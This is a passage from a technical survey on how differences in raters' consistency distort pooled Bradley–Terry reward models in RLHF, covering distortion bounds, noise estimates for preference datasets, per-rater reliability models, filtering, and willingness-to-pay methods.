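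|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1.0 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.5 |
| y | 0.4 | 2 | 69% | 0.8 |

The reward model ranks y above x, although every rater in both pools values x more. More comparisons of the same kind would only increase the statistical confidence in the wrong order.

The reversal occurs only because different mixes of raters compared x and y with the reference. If the same mix had judged both, x would have scored higher. Direct comparisons between x and y also help. If an equal mix of the two pools made them as often as raters compared each response with the reference, the fitted scores would be about 0.84 for x and 0.46 for y. Randomly assigning pairs to raters therefore prevents the worst distortions, even if nobody measures λ.

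### When raters want different things

In the cases so far, pooling distorted a reward that everyone shared. When raters disagree, it also affects whose preferences count. For small gaps, σ(t) is close to ½ + t/4. Putting this into the formula for the pooled gap gives

fitted gap ≈ average of λ_iΔ_i.

The reward model weights each rater's utility by that rater's consistency, λ. Suppose the consistent half of a population (λ = 2) prefers a by 0.2 and the noisy half (λ = 0.5) prefers b by 0.4. On average, people prefer b by 0.1, but the fitted gap is (2 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.4)/2 = 0.1 in favour of a.

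Consistent raters can also outweigh a larger group of noisy ones. If 60% of raters have a λ of 0.5 and prefer a by 1, and 40% have a λ of 2 and prefer b by 1, raters pick b 58% of the time. Giving noisy raters less weight makes sense when everyone is trying to report the same thing, such as which answer is factually correct, but it is harder to defend when they are reporting what they want. Feit found that older people chose computers less consistently than younger ones, and if that were also true of annotators, a pooled reward would reflect older people's tastes less. But choices reveal only λ_iΔ_i, so they can't show whether a rater has little influence because of noise or because of mild preferences, which should have less influence if the aim is to maximise total utility.

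For larger gaps, the weighting depends less on λ. A very consistent rater with a definite preference picks the same response almost every time, so a stronger preference hardly changes their choices. The pooled gap then depends mostly on how many raters prefer each response, and firm disagreement looks like a weak preference that everybody shares. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when each rater makes only one comparison, an evenly split population can't be distinguished from an indifferent one.

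### Borda scores and the worst case

Pooled reward models rank responses by a voting rule called the Borda count. A response's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly chosen competitor. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. In the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model, each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. Because a higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate against the same competitors, the rewards and the actual win rates put the responses in the same order. The result assumes unlimited data and a separate reward for every response. It also implies that rewards depend on the competitors, so adding near-copies of one response to the set can change the rewards of all the others.

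Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use this link to work out how much pooling can cost people who want different things. They define a method's distortion as the highest average utility that any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility that the method's policy achieves, in the worst case. For RLHF, they prove that the distortion is at most

(λ/2 · (1 + e^(−λ))/(1 − e^(−λ)))².

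This is 1.17 when λ is 1 and 6.42 when λ is 5. In other words, the response with the highest reward has at least 85% of the best possible average utility when λ is 1, but the guarantee drops to 16% when λ is 5. The proof assumes that:

- every utility lies between 0 and 1, which gives λ a definite meaning
- all raters have the same λ
- the two responses in a pair are independent draws from the same distribution
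- there are unlimited comparisons and no KL penalty.

The guarantee gets worse as raters become more consistent because the noise in their choices carries the information about preference strength. Suppose 19% of raters value a at 1 and b at 0, while the other 81% value b at 0.1 and a at 0. The average utility is 0.19 for a and 0.081 for b. With a λ of 1, raters pick a 52.4% of the time, so the reward model ranks the two correctly. With a λ of 5, they pick a only 49.5% of the time, so the model ranks b higher. By then the minority's picks are already close to unanimous, while the majority's slight preference for b shows much more clearly in its picks.

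Some of this loss is unavoidable. Gölz and colleagues show that if each rater makes one comparison and there are many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below the square root of their bound for RLHF. This square root is 1.08 when λ is 1 and 2.53 when λ is 5. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a chatbot to win comparisons against any rival policy instead of fitting scores, achieves this minimum. If there is a limit on how far the chatbot may move from its starting policy, RLHF can do much worse than its bound, with a worst-case distortion that grows exponentially with λ. Their example relies on the starting policy rarely producing the response that wins most comparisons.

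The bound covers differences in taste but not in consistency. The same proof works when λ varies between raters, provided that every pair goes to the same mix of people, but the bound becomes

((λ_max/4) / (σ(λ_min) − ½))².

The bound is 1.04 if every rater's λ is 0.5 and 1.72 if every rater's λ is 2, but it is 16.7 for a population whose λ ranges from 0.5 to 2. The true worst case may be lower, but even a simple example shows a large distortion. Suppose 28% of raters are noisy (λ = 0.5) and value a at 1 and b at 0, while the rest are consistent (λ = 2) and value a at 0 and b at 0.1. Raters pick b slightly more than half the time, although a is worth almost four times as much on average.

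### How much consistency differs in real data

Whether these effects matter in practice depends on how much λ varies, which nobody has measured well for the main preference datasets. The available figures combine noise with other things. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, a program that flags labels likely to be wrong, on five datasets.

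| Dataset | Who labelled it | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

If these were error rates on pairs with the same true gap, λ would be about 47 times as large in PKU-SafeRLHF as in SHP, which is hard to believe. Cleanlab relies on a classifier's predictions, so it also flags correct labels that the classifier fails to predict. Pan and colleagues' approach also evaluates responses one at a time, which probably makes datasets of close pairs look worse, since a good answer can lose to a slightly better one.

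Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, used a different check. They scored both responses in every pair with an independent reward model and counted how often the response marked as better in the dataset scored higher. The two agreed on only 70–80% of pairs in UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and two other general datasets. Agreement was higher in a dataset of programming answers, perhaps because syntax errors are easy to spot. UltraFeedback therefore looks about 6% wrong by the earlier method and 20–30% wrong by this one. They also found that the score differences in HelpSteer cluster near zero, which suggests that its paired responses are close in quality. Careful raters would disagree with the reward model fairly often on such pairs.

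Repeated judgements by the same person give better evidence about individual raters. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for cases where one person had rated two very similar items on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases (19.9%). In PluriHarms, which contains ratings of how harmful various requests are, they differed by that much in 240 of 673 cases (35.7%). The two rates aren't comparable, because Ghafouri and colleagues used a looser definition of "similar" for PluriHarms. One PRISM participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

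Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the more consistent half of the raters in PluriHarms gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points higher on average. Removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. Part of the difference in ratings may be an artefact of the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But if consistent raters really do judge requests to be more harmful, a method that gives them more weight will also make the chatbot stricter. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in consistency, so a developer couldn't easily predict which people would lose influence.

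### Experiments on mixing, reweighting and filtering

The worked cases and the distortion bound are derivations. The experiments below support parts of the argument, but none of them measured λ in separate pools of raters and then tracked its effect on the reward gaps.

Lin and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that uncertain labels shrink reward gaps. They trained reward models on about 100,000 pairs, using either ordinary labels, which treat each preference as certain, or "soft" labels, which give it a probability, such as 90%. On average, training on noisy choices has the same effect as training on soft labels equal to the choice probabilities, so soft labels are a reasonable stand-in for less consistent raters. With Bradley–Terry training, soft labels reduced the average gap on new pairs to between 82% and 90% of its size with ordinary labels. Accuracy changed by no more than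 0.1 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the reduction. The gap shrank most when Lin and colleagues shuffled the soft labels among pairs, so the reduction depended on which pairs had uncertain labels as well as on the average amount of uncertainty.

Developers who combine datasets often give every comparison the same weight or every dataset the same total weight, as *AutoMixAlign* (2025) describes. Neither method corrects a difference in λ. If only the noisy pool labels medical answers, doubling the weight on its labels leaves the best-fitting medical gap at 0.5, because the share of raters who pick each answer hasn't changed. When both pools judge the same pairs, weighting changes the fitted gaps but doesn't help much. In the example with an equal mix of raters, doubling the weight on the consistent half leaves the ratio between the two gaps at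 about 3 instead of 4. A model that gives each rater u a separate scale, such as the σ(γ_u(s_i − s_j)) in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026), addresses the difference in λ directly.

Reweighting can still improve a reward model for other reasons. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) learned a separate weight for each training comparison, choosing the weights that gave the best predictions on a small set of trusted comparisons. Their training data came from Arena, a website where people vote on chatbot answers. When they added 110,000 labels from Google's Gemini 3 Flash to 45,000 human ones and weighted all of them equally, the reward model did no better than with the human labels alone. With learned weights, it did better than with either source alone. Learned weights also undid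 most of the damage from adding votes that Arena had identified as coming from bots or adversarial users.

The improvement was large for science, mathematics and programming questions, where the average loss on new comparisons fell from 0.663 to 0.557. Pure guessing gives 0.693, so the unweighted model had learned very little about these questions. In a separate comparison, the loss was 0.578 with learned weights and 0.619 with the best method that only discarded the least useful examples. A lower loss doesn't prove that the rankings improved, because the loss also falls when reward gaps get closer to the right size for the trusted raters. But when Driss and colleagues used learned weights to rank chatbots by quality, the correlation with the ranking from human votes rose from 0.54 to 0.63. The weights respond to relevance as well as noise, so we can't tell from these experiments how much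 of the gain came from handling unequal consistency.

Djuhera and colleagues' results are similarly mixed. They built a new dataset, UltraMix, from pairs in their five datasets. It is 30% smaller than TuluDPO, the best of the five, and training on it raised one chatbot's average score across 14 benchmarks from 53.96 to 56.04 and another's from 59.56 to 62.05. Their first attempt kept only pairs with well-written prompts and a preferred response that the independent reward model also favoured, and it raised the scores by just 0.2 and 0.9 points. Most of the improvement came when they added back more pairs on mathematics, programming and following instructions, so the choice of subjects seems to have mattered more than removing doubtful labels.

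Pan and colleagues tested a filter that discards labels that conflict with those of similar responses. With the filter, the mean squared error fell by about a quarter on HelpSteer, from 0.083 to 0.063, and by just over a third on PKU-SafeRLHF, from 0.089 to 0.057. They had deliberately reversed some of the training labels, so these results show that the filter can cope with artificial errors. Real raters may disagree with the consensus because they made a mistake or because they have different preferences, and the filter would tend to discard both kinds of label.

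Filtering out dissenting labels widens reward gaps, which is the opposite of noise's effect. If 75% of raters prefer one response, the fitted gap is 1.10. A filter that removes half of the dissenting labels raises it to 1.79, although nobody's preferences have changed. A developer who filters one subject more heavily than another could therefore create the same imbalance between subjects that unequally consistent raters do.

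To test the predictions about subjects, a developer could take data in which the same people labelled two subjects, randomly reverse some of the labels in one subject, and train one chatbot on the original data and another on the altered data. If the derivation is right, the second chatbot should improve less in the subject with the reversed labels, even if its reward model still ranks most answers in that subject correctly.

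## Estimating each rater's consistency from pooled comparisons

If a dataset records who made each comparison, an analyst can try to undo the distortion from pooling by giving every rater i their own scale parameter:

P(i picks a over b) = σ(λ_i(r_a − r_b)).

The reward r has no subscript because all raters share it. Some assumption like this is necessary, since choices don't determine both individual tastes and individual scales. But it means the model can represent a rater who keeps disagreeing with the others only as noisy or as marking the answers the wrong way round.

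### What the choices identify

Suppose Ana and Ben again have log-odds of 2.20 and 1.10 on the same pair. In the model, both face the same reward gap, so it cancels when we divide their log-odds, and Ana's λ is twice Ben's. The analyst can estimate only such ratios from the choices, and so has to fix one rater's λ or the spread of the rewards. If Ben actually cares half as much as Ana, the analyst will still estimate that he is twice as noisy.

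The raters' comparisons also have to overlap. If Ana compares only a with b, and Ben compares only b with c, any ratio between their λs will fit, because we can adjust the two reward gaps to match. We can find the ratio if Ben also compares a with b. We can also find it if Ana judges both pairs and Ben compares a with c, because the gap between a and c is the sum of the other two.

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, show that if the comparisons link all the items, there is a single best set of rewards for any given λs. Linking the items isn't enough to identify the λs, however. Ana's and Ben's first set of comparisons links a, b and c, but we can't tell from it whether Ana or Ben is noisier. Software may still print an estimate, which will depend on the software's starting values and built-in assumptions.

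Estimating separate λs therefore doesn't help when one pool of raters labels only programming answers and another labels only medical ones. The developer would have to give both pools some of the same pairs and assume that each pool is as consistent on those pairs as on its own subject.

### Raters who reverse the labels

A rater with a λ of −2 picks the worse of two answers 88% of the time when their rewards differ by 1. A careful rater who misread the instructions and always marked the answer they thought was worse would choose this way. These choices are as informative as those of a rater with a λ of 2, because the negative λ accounts for the reversal. *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2019), which introduced this family of models, treats the size of λ as a rater's accuracy and its sign as their trustworthiness.

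Negative values of λ create another ambiguity, because flipping the sign of every reward and every λ reverses the ranking without changing the probabilities. Jin and colleagues' algorithm starts with every λ at 1, which amounts to assuming that most raters are trustworthy.

This can go wrong when data are scarce. Jin and colleagues measured success by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for a reversed one. In one simulation with a fifth of the possible answers recorded, tau averaged 0.81 with a standard deviation of 0.05. When a third of the raters reversed their labels, the average fell to 0.71 and the standard deviation rose to 0.38, probably because some runs ended with the ranking nearly reversed.

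### Fitting rewards and consistency in turn

Fitting the rewards and the λs together is hard, because the likelihood can have several peaks. Fitting either one with the other held fixed is easy, so the usual methods alternate:

1. Set every λ to 1 and fit the rewards, as in an ordinary Bradley–Terry model.
2. Hold the rewards fixed. For each rater, fit a logit that predicts their choices from the reward gaps. Its single coefficient is the rater's λ.
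3. Hold the λs fixed and refit the rewards, multiplying each gap by the λ of the rater who judged it.
4. Rescale the rewards to a fixed spread, adjust the λs to compensate, and repeat from step 2 until the estimates settle.

Step 3 gives consistent raters more influence. When two answers are close, one pick by a rater with a λ of 2 counts as much as four picks by raters with a λ of 0.5.

Jin and colleagues take a small step towards the best fit in each update instead of solving for it fully. Shejole and colleagues give each comparison a temporary weight that turns the logistic likelihood into a quadratic one, so both updates have exact formulas. On about 250,000 comparisons, their method took 6.6 seconds and the earlier method took 83 seconds.

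Neither method is certain to find the best overall fit. Jin and colleagues' proof requires starting values close to the truth. Shejole and colleagues prove that each round gets close to the best solution of its own quadratic problem, but they assume that all rewards lie between −0.1 and 0.1 and that no λ exceeds 1. Under those assumptions, no rater could pick the better item more than 55% of the time. The number of comparisons must also grow with the product of the number of raters and the number of items. In their largest dataset, that product is about 37 million, roughly 150 times the number of comparisons. Their experiments are therefore a better guide than the proof to how the method performs.

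### Results where the right answer is known

Both groups tested their methods on questions with known answers: which country has more people, which text is harder to read, and which of two photographed people is older. The table gives Kendall's tau between the estimated and true rankings.

| Task | Raters | One λ for everyone | A λ for each rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country populations (Jin and colleagues) | 199 | 0.752 | 0.790 |
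| Reading difficulty (Jin and colleagues) | 624 | 0.347 | 0.376 |
| Reading difficulty (Shejole and colleagues) | 624 | 0.341 | 0.370 |
| Ages in photographs (Shejole and colleagues) | 4,091 | 0.575 | 0.580 |

The gains are small. With only 15 countries, the improvement in the first row means that the method put 94 of the 105 pairs in the right order instead of 92. Jin and colleagues also report each method's best result across four settings, and with two of them the advantage on countries disappeared. On reading difficulty, CrowdBT, an older method that gives each rater a probability of reporting the opposite of their judgement, did slightly better than Shejole and colleagues' method (0.378).

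The photograph dataset left little room for improvement because its creators had already removed workers who failed easy test questions. When Shejole and colleagues added fake workers who guessed, always chose the same side or reversed their answers, the ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking became much worse. Methods with a λ for each worker held up best, even when 44% of the workers were fake.

Simulations by Jin and colleagues show that separate λs help when raters differ. In one, three of nine raters had a λ of 10 and the other six had a λ of 0.25. Separate λs raised tau from 0.88 to 0.96, and from 0.61 to 0.97 when a third of the raters reversed their labels. When all nine raters were equally consistent, separate λs gave no benefit, and with few comparisons they made the ranking slightly worse (0.81 instead of 0.82).

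### Raters who either judge or guess

Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, describe unreliable raters differently. They assume that rater i follows the Bradley–Terry model with probability q_i and otherwise flips a coin:

P(i picks a over b) = q_i σ(r_a − r_b) + (1 − q_i)/2.

This is the constant error rate from robot training, except that each rater has their own rate. It describes raters who sometimes stop paying attention, whereas a low λ is better for raters who find close pairs hard but still get easy ones right.

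The fitting method estimates the probability that each pick was a real judgement, and weights the pick by that probability. Suppose a rater judges with probability q = 0.8 and otherwise picks either option with equal probability, and the current scores imply that a beats b 90% of the time. If the rater picks a, the probability that they were judging is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.10), or 88%. If they pick b, it is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.10), or 44%. This rater's vote against the current ranking therefore counts about half as much as their vote for it.

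Aczel and colleagues tested the method on judgements of images from 28 compression programs. Some raters had passed checks of their colour vision, contrast sensitivity and display. The researchers resampled the raters 10,000 times and counted how often each method ranked the official winner first.

| Method | Screened raters | Unscreened raters |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, all raters equal | 98.9% | 23.6% |
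| CrowdBT | 97.2% | 32.4% |
| Judge or guess | 99.9% | 61.4% |

With unscreened raters, the new method was much better at identifying the winner but only slightly better at the full ranking, where Kendall's tau rose from 0.837 to 0.843. All three methods did far better with screened raters, which suggests that screening mattered more than the choice of model, although the two groups also contained different people. Mabyduck, a company that sells rater evaluation, funded the study of these images and employed two of the three researchers.

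### Raters with few labels

A rater who has judged five pairs and agreed with the shared reward on all of them would get an infinite λ in step 2, since no finite value fits perfect agreement as well. The standard remedy is shrinkage, which pulls an estimate towards the average for all raters, and pulls harder when it rests on few labels. *PEBS* uses this formula:

shrunken estimate = ω × own estimate + (1 − ω) × average, where ω = τ²/(τ² + V).

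Here τ² is the variance of the true λ across raters, and V is the squared standard error of the rater's raw estimate. Suppose λ averages 1 across raters, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and two raters each have a raw estimate of 2. The first has judged 10 pairs and has a standard error of about 0.98, so ω is 0.21 and the estimate shrinks to 1.21. The second has judged 160 pairs and has a standard error of about 0.24, so ω is 0.81 and the estimate shrinks only to 1.81.

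Aczel and colleagues get a similar effect by giving q a Beta prior, which works like adding imaginary earlier picks to the rater's data. Suppose the prior is worth ten picks, eight of them real judgements. If half of a rater's actual picks look like real judgements, the estimate of q is (2 + 8)/(4 + 10), or 0.71, after four picks and 0.51 after 400. Shejole and colleagues use a normal prior on λ.

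Shrinkage reduces the average error but makes some estimates worse. In *PEBS*, it improved the estimates for 72% of raters and worsened them for 28%. If people from small groups supplied fewer labels, shrinkage would erase more of what is unusual about them, so *PEBS* recommends checking how it affects minority raters.

### Different use of a rating scale

*PEBS* applies shrinkage to a different problem from choice noise. When people rate answers from 0 to 100, one person may give most answers between 60 and 80 while another uses the whole scale. *PEBS* models rater i's rating as

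rating = slope_i × reward + offset_i + noise.

A rater with a small slope can still be consistent. Someone who always gives the better answer 65 and the worse one 60 uses little of the scale but would choose the better answer every time. The offset can't affect a choice, because it adds the same amount to both ratings.

On ratings from 1,394 people in PRISM, *PEBS* reduced the typical prediction error from 25.5 points to 23.3 (8.6%). Adjusting the offsets alone reduced it by 7.5%. The share of pairs that the model ordered correctly stayed at 68.3%, because a rater's slope and offset don't change which answer gets the higher score unless the slope is negative. On MultiPref, where people compared answers instead of scoring them from 0 to 100, the error fell by just 0.5%, so a developer who has only comparisons can't expect much from this correction.

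### Applying rater reliability to chatbots

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, predict λ from a rater's recorded characteristics instead of estimating it separately for each person. This lets them assign a λ to raters who have made only a few comparisons. They fitted the model to 42,306 pairs from PRISM, using 38 features such as age, education and experience with chatbots. They fixed the coefficient of one feature to set the unit.

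Raters aged 45 to 54 had a λ 0.25 higher than the baseline group's (95% interval 0.247 to 0.257). Being somewhat familiar with chatbots raised λ by 0.20, while fluent English raised it by only 0.01. Liu and colleagues interpret a higher λ as greater rationality, but it could equally mean stronger preferences or closer agreement with the shared reward. The intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat all the pairs as independent although each person contributed about 28. In *PEBS*, age, education and four other characteristics explained almost none of the differences in how PRISM participants used the rating scale, so a rater's profile may be a poor substitute for data from that rater.

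Liu and colleagues also calculate a confidence interval for the difference between two rewards. Two film reviews scored 0.494 and 0.472, but the interval for the difference ran from −1.14 to 1.18, so the data can't show which was better. They then chose among several answers to a question by picking the one with the highest lower bound instead of the highest estimate. With 128 answers to choose from, this raised the average score given by an independent reward model from 244.3 to 249.7. Both methods used the same λs, so the experiment shows a benefit from caution but not from modelling consistency.

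Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate a table of probabilities for each rater and don't use λ. The table shows how often the rater marks A, B or a tie when the true preference is A, when it is B, and when it is a tie. The reliability score is the average probability of giving the right label. The model gives each rater the same error rates for every pair, so it doesn't directly account for some pairs being closer than others.

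They drop pairs whose most likely true label is a tie and give less weight to pairs on which reliable raters disagree. The weighting is mild. In its basic form, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and an evenly split pair still gets 0.5.

They trained chatbots with and without the method on MultiPref, which contains 10,461 pairs labelled by 227 people. With DPO, the method raised Llama 3 8B's win rate on a benchmark of difficult questions from 43.7% to 46.6% but lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's from 78.2% to 77.1%. The largest gain on this benchmark came from training Llama on HelpSteer2 with SimPO, a variant of DPO, where the method raised the win rate from 6.1% to 26.1%. But Llama's win rate was 36.9% before any of this training, so the method only made the drop smaller.

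It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from knowing which raters were reliable. On MultiPref, the method labelled 29% of pairs as ties and discarded them, whereas a simple vote labelled 12% as ties. Huang and colleagues show that the method worked better than removing the pairs on which raters felt least confident, but they didn't compare it with removing the pairs on which the vote was closest. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated everyone who supplied the first label for a pair as one rater, everyone who supplied the second as another, and so on. The resulting reliability scores can't measure any individual's reliability. Even on MultiPref, most of the raters who scored below 0.4 had simply labelled very few pairs.

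### When disagreement looks like noise

A rater who often disagrees with the others is usually wrong in tests about populations or ages, but may just want something different when judging chatbots. Suppose the shared reward is higher by 1 for one answer in every pair. Eva prefers that answer in half of the pairs and the other answer in the rest, perhaps because she dislikes the flattery that most raters reward. In each pair, she picks the answer she prefers 90% of the time.

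Eva agrees with the shared reward on 50% of her picks (half of 90% plus half of 10%), so her fitted λ is zero and she has no influence, even on pairs where she and the majority agree. The judge-or-guess model also gives her no influence, because only q = 0 fits 50% agreement.

| Rater | Agrees with the shared reward | Fitted λ | Gives the same answer twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never reverses it | 90% | 2.20 | 82% |
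| Reverses it on a quarter of pairs | 70% | 0.85 | 82% |
| Eva, who reverses it on half | 50% | 0 | 82% |
| Reverses it on every pair | 10% | −2.20 | 82% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 0 | 50% |

The rater in the fourth row fares worse than Eva. If they sincerely hold the opposite view, the negative λ makes each of their votes count against what they want.

The effect is large when many raters share a minority view. Suppose 70% of raters follow the majority on every pair and 30% choose as Eva does. On the disputed pairs, 66% of all picks go to the majority's favourite, so an ordinary pooled model fits a gap of 0.66. With plenty of comparisons and a λ for each rater, the best fit gives Eva's group a λ of zero, which treats their disagreement as noise. With the majority's λ set to 1, the gap on the disputed pairs is then 2.20, the same as on pairs where everybody agrees, so the fitted reward no longer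 reflects the disagreement.

Aczel and colleagues report correlations of 0.55 and 0.72 between raters' estimated quality and their agreement with the final ranking. Because they estimate quality from agreement, these correlations don't show that the method has found the careless raters. Some of their unscreened raters agreed with the ranking less than half the time. If those raters made enough comparisons, guessing is unlikely to explain this, and reversed labels or different criteria are more plausible.

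Showing some pairs twice is a better check, because Eva repeats her choices much more often than a coin-flipper does. Twenty repeated pairs are enough for a rough test. A coin-flipper would repeat 15 or more choices only about 2% of the time, and Eva would do so about 86% of the time. The analyst should swap the positions of the two answers the second time, or someone who always clicks on the left will look perfectly consistent. Repeats can't expose every shortcut, because a rater who always picks the longer answer will pick it again. They also can't separate noise from weak preferences, since both make people contradict themselves.

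### Weighting, filtering or separate rewards

Weighting raters by λ suits questions of fact better than questions of taste, where it reduces the influence of people like Eva. The method uses some information from everyone, so the developer doesn't have to decide who is good enough to keep. It needs overlapping comparisons and enough labels per rater to estimate λ.

Filtering raters is simpler, and the image study suggests that a good screen can help more than a better model. Screening is safest when it doesn't depend on the rater's opinions, as with a vision check, a check for choosing an answer nobody could reasonably prefer, or repeated pairs. Removing raters for disagreeing with the consensus would discard Eva's judgments, just as a λ of zero would.

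Filtering can also discard useful information about the size of reward gaps. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) found in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* that a noisier rater is often more informative than a consistent one. When two answers differ by 2, a rater with a λ of 5 almost never picks the worse one, so their choices show which answer is better but not by how much. One choice from a rater with a λ of 1 contains about 90 times as much information about the size of that gap, as measured by Fisher information. When the gap is 0.2, the consistent rater's choice contains about 20 times as much as the noisy rater's. Barnett and colleagues assume that the developer knows each rater's λ. A noisy rater whose λ is unknown is less useful, because a small gap and a small λ have the same effect on choices.

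Fitting a separate reward for each rater preserves real disagreement, such as Eva's dislike of flattery. The main obstacle is that each rater provides too few labels. The reward model that Liu and colleagues trained on PRISM has 2,048 weights, too many to estimate from one person's 28 pairs. A developer can instead describe each person by a few taste weights, or fit one reward for each group of similar raters.

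If each rater has a separate reward, the developer also has to combine them. Each fitted reward still includes its rater's λ, so adding the rewards gives consistent raters more influence again. The developer can instead rescale the rewards to the same spread, which assumes that all raters care equally, or count how many raters prefer each response, which ignores how much they care.

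## Collecting information that fixes the scale

Choices reveal only the product of a rater's consistency and the strength of their preference, so separating the two requires another measurement. Researchers can attach prices to the options, set tasks with known rewards, time the choices, or ask people how strong their preferences are. Each approach assumes that people have something in common, such as using a rating scale in the same way. Researchers can plan for a defensible assumption before collecting the data more easily than they can find one afterwards.

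### Comparing what people would pay

Suppose an option's utility rises by w_x for each unit of some attribute x and falls by w_c for each dollar it costs. In a logit, one more unit of x adds λw_x to the log-odds of choosing the option, and a price rise of m dollars takes away λw_c m. The two cancel out when λw_x = λw_c m, so the most the person would pay for the extra unit is

m = λw_x / λw_c = w_x / w_c.

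The common attribute can be something other than money, such as answer length. An annotation project could work out how many extra words raters would read to get an answer that cites its sources.

The ratio is unreliable if people barely respond to the common attribute. Suppose the coefficient for a benefit is 1.5 and the cost coefficient is −0.05 with a standard error of 0.02. Plausible cost coefficients range from about −0.09 to −0.01, so the benefit could be worth between $17 and $139.

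Poe, Giraud and Loomis (2005), in *Computational methods for measuring the difference of empirical distributions*, describe a way to compare two independent groups that copes with such lopsided uncertainty:

1. For each group, draw many plausible sets of coefficients from the fitted model, or refit the model to resampled data. Calculate willingness to pay from each set.
2. Subtract every value in one group from every value in the other.
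3. Find the share of differences that fall on the other side of zero from most of them. This is the one-sided p-value.

Aizaki's *mded*, a package for R, carries out the last two steps. With 10,000 draws per group, it computes 100 million differences.

Some researchers instead check whether the groups' confidence intervals overlap, but this misses real differences. If one group would pay $30 and the other $40, each with a standard error of $3, the 95% intervals ($24–36 and $34–46) overlap slightly. But only about 0.9% of the differences would have the wrong sign, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.02.

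A non-significant result doesn't show that two groups would pay the same. *Taste or Scale?*, the 2026 demonstration with simulated patients and caregivers, used this test with 40,000 draws and found no significant differences. The table gives its estimates, with approximate 95% intervals calculated from the p-values assuming normal distributions.

| | Patients' value minus caregivers' | p-value | Approximate 95% interval |
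|---|---|---|---|
| One more month of life | −$8,047 | 0.054 | −$16,200 to $100 |
| One level of side effects | $223 | 0.87 | −$2,400 to $2,900 |
| Ten points of survival rate | −$28,054 | 0.31 | −$82,000 to $26,000 |

The paper calls these gaps negligible, but the most expensive treatment in the simulation cost only $20,000. The true differences were zero because the simulation gave both groups the same tastes, but a researcher studying real patients would not know that. The same results would then be compatible with patients valuing a month of life at $16,000 less than caregivers do. To argue that two groups are alike, a researcher should decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then check that the whole interval falls within that limit.

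Willingness to pay also can't show who cares more, because money matters more to some people than to others. Suppose two patients would benefit equally from a treatment, but a dollar matters half as much to the richer one. The richer patient would pay twice as much. If a developer weighted each rater's preferences by willingness to pay, rich raters would have more influence.

### A pricing decision that depends on the scale

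Ratios are enough to find out whether buyers would pay an extra $20 for a feature, but a firm with competitors needs to know λ as well. Hauser, Eggers and Selove (2019), in *The Strategic Implications of Scale in Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, show that both the price a firm should expect to charge and the product it should sell can depend on λ. (Conjoint analysis is the market researchers' name for experiments like these.)

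The higher λ is, the more customers a small price cut wins over, so firms compete harder on price and charge less. In the simplest case, two firms sell identical products that cost nothing to make, and every customer buys one. If each extra dollar a firm charges lowers the log-odds that a customer buys from it by λ, both firms charge 2/λ, which is $200 if λ is 0.01 and $100 if λ is 0.02. The prices differ even if every customer's willingness to pay for every feature is the same.

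Hauser and colleagues tested how much survey design affects λ. They showed people 18 sets of three smartwatches that differed in colour, face, band and price, and asked them to choose one from each set and say whether they would really buy it. They used 16 of the sets to fit the model and the other two to check it. They showed some respondents realistic images and others mostly text. They also told some that one respondent in 500 would receive a watch, cash or both, worth $500 in total, based on their answers, while for others the prize didn't depend on their answers.

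Three weeks later, the same people chose from 12 watches or none, which Hauser and colleagues considered closer to shopping. For the 1,044 people in the final sample, they estimated λ in each task relative to the text survey without incentives:

| Survey | λ in the survey | λ in the later task |
|---|---|---|
| Text, no incentive | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Text, incentive | 0.96 | 0.41 |
| Realistic images, no incentive | 0.89 | 0.53 |
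| Realistic images, incentive | 0.86 | 0.61 |

The text survey without incentives had the highest λ but correctly predicted only 24% of choices in the later task, compared with 39% for the survey with both improvements (guessing would get about 8%). A high λ is therefore not a reliable sign of good data. Hauser and colleagues suggest that text questions are easy to answer consistently but less like real shopping. To correct for this, they multiply all the coefficients by the λ from the later task before simulating the market. A firm that had run only the text survey would shrink its coefficients to 35% of their original size.

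The correction can change which product a firm should sell. In one simulation, a firm sells a silver watch, the colour about two thirds of respondents preferred, and a second firm decides between silver and gold.

| Relative λ | Second firm's profit from silver | Second firm's profit from gold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 72.7 | 81.2 |
| 0.4 | 112.6 | 106.6 |

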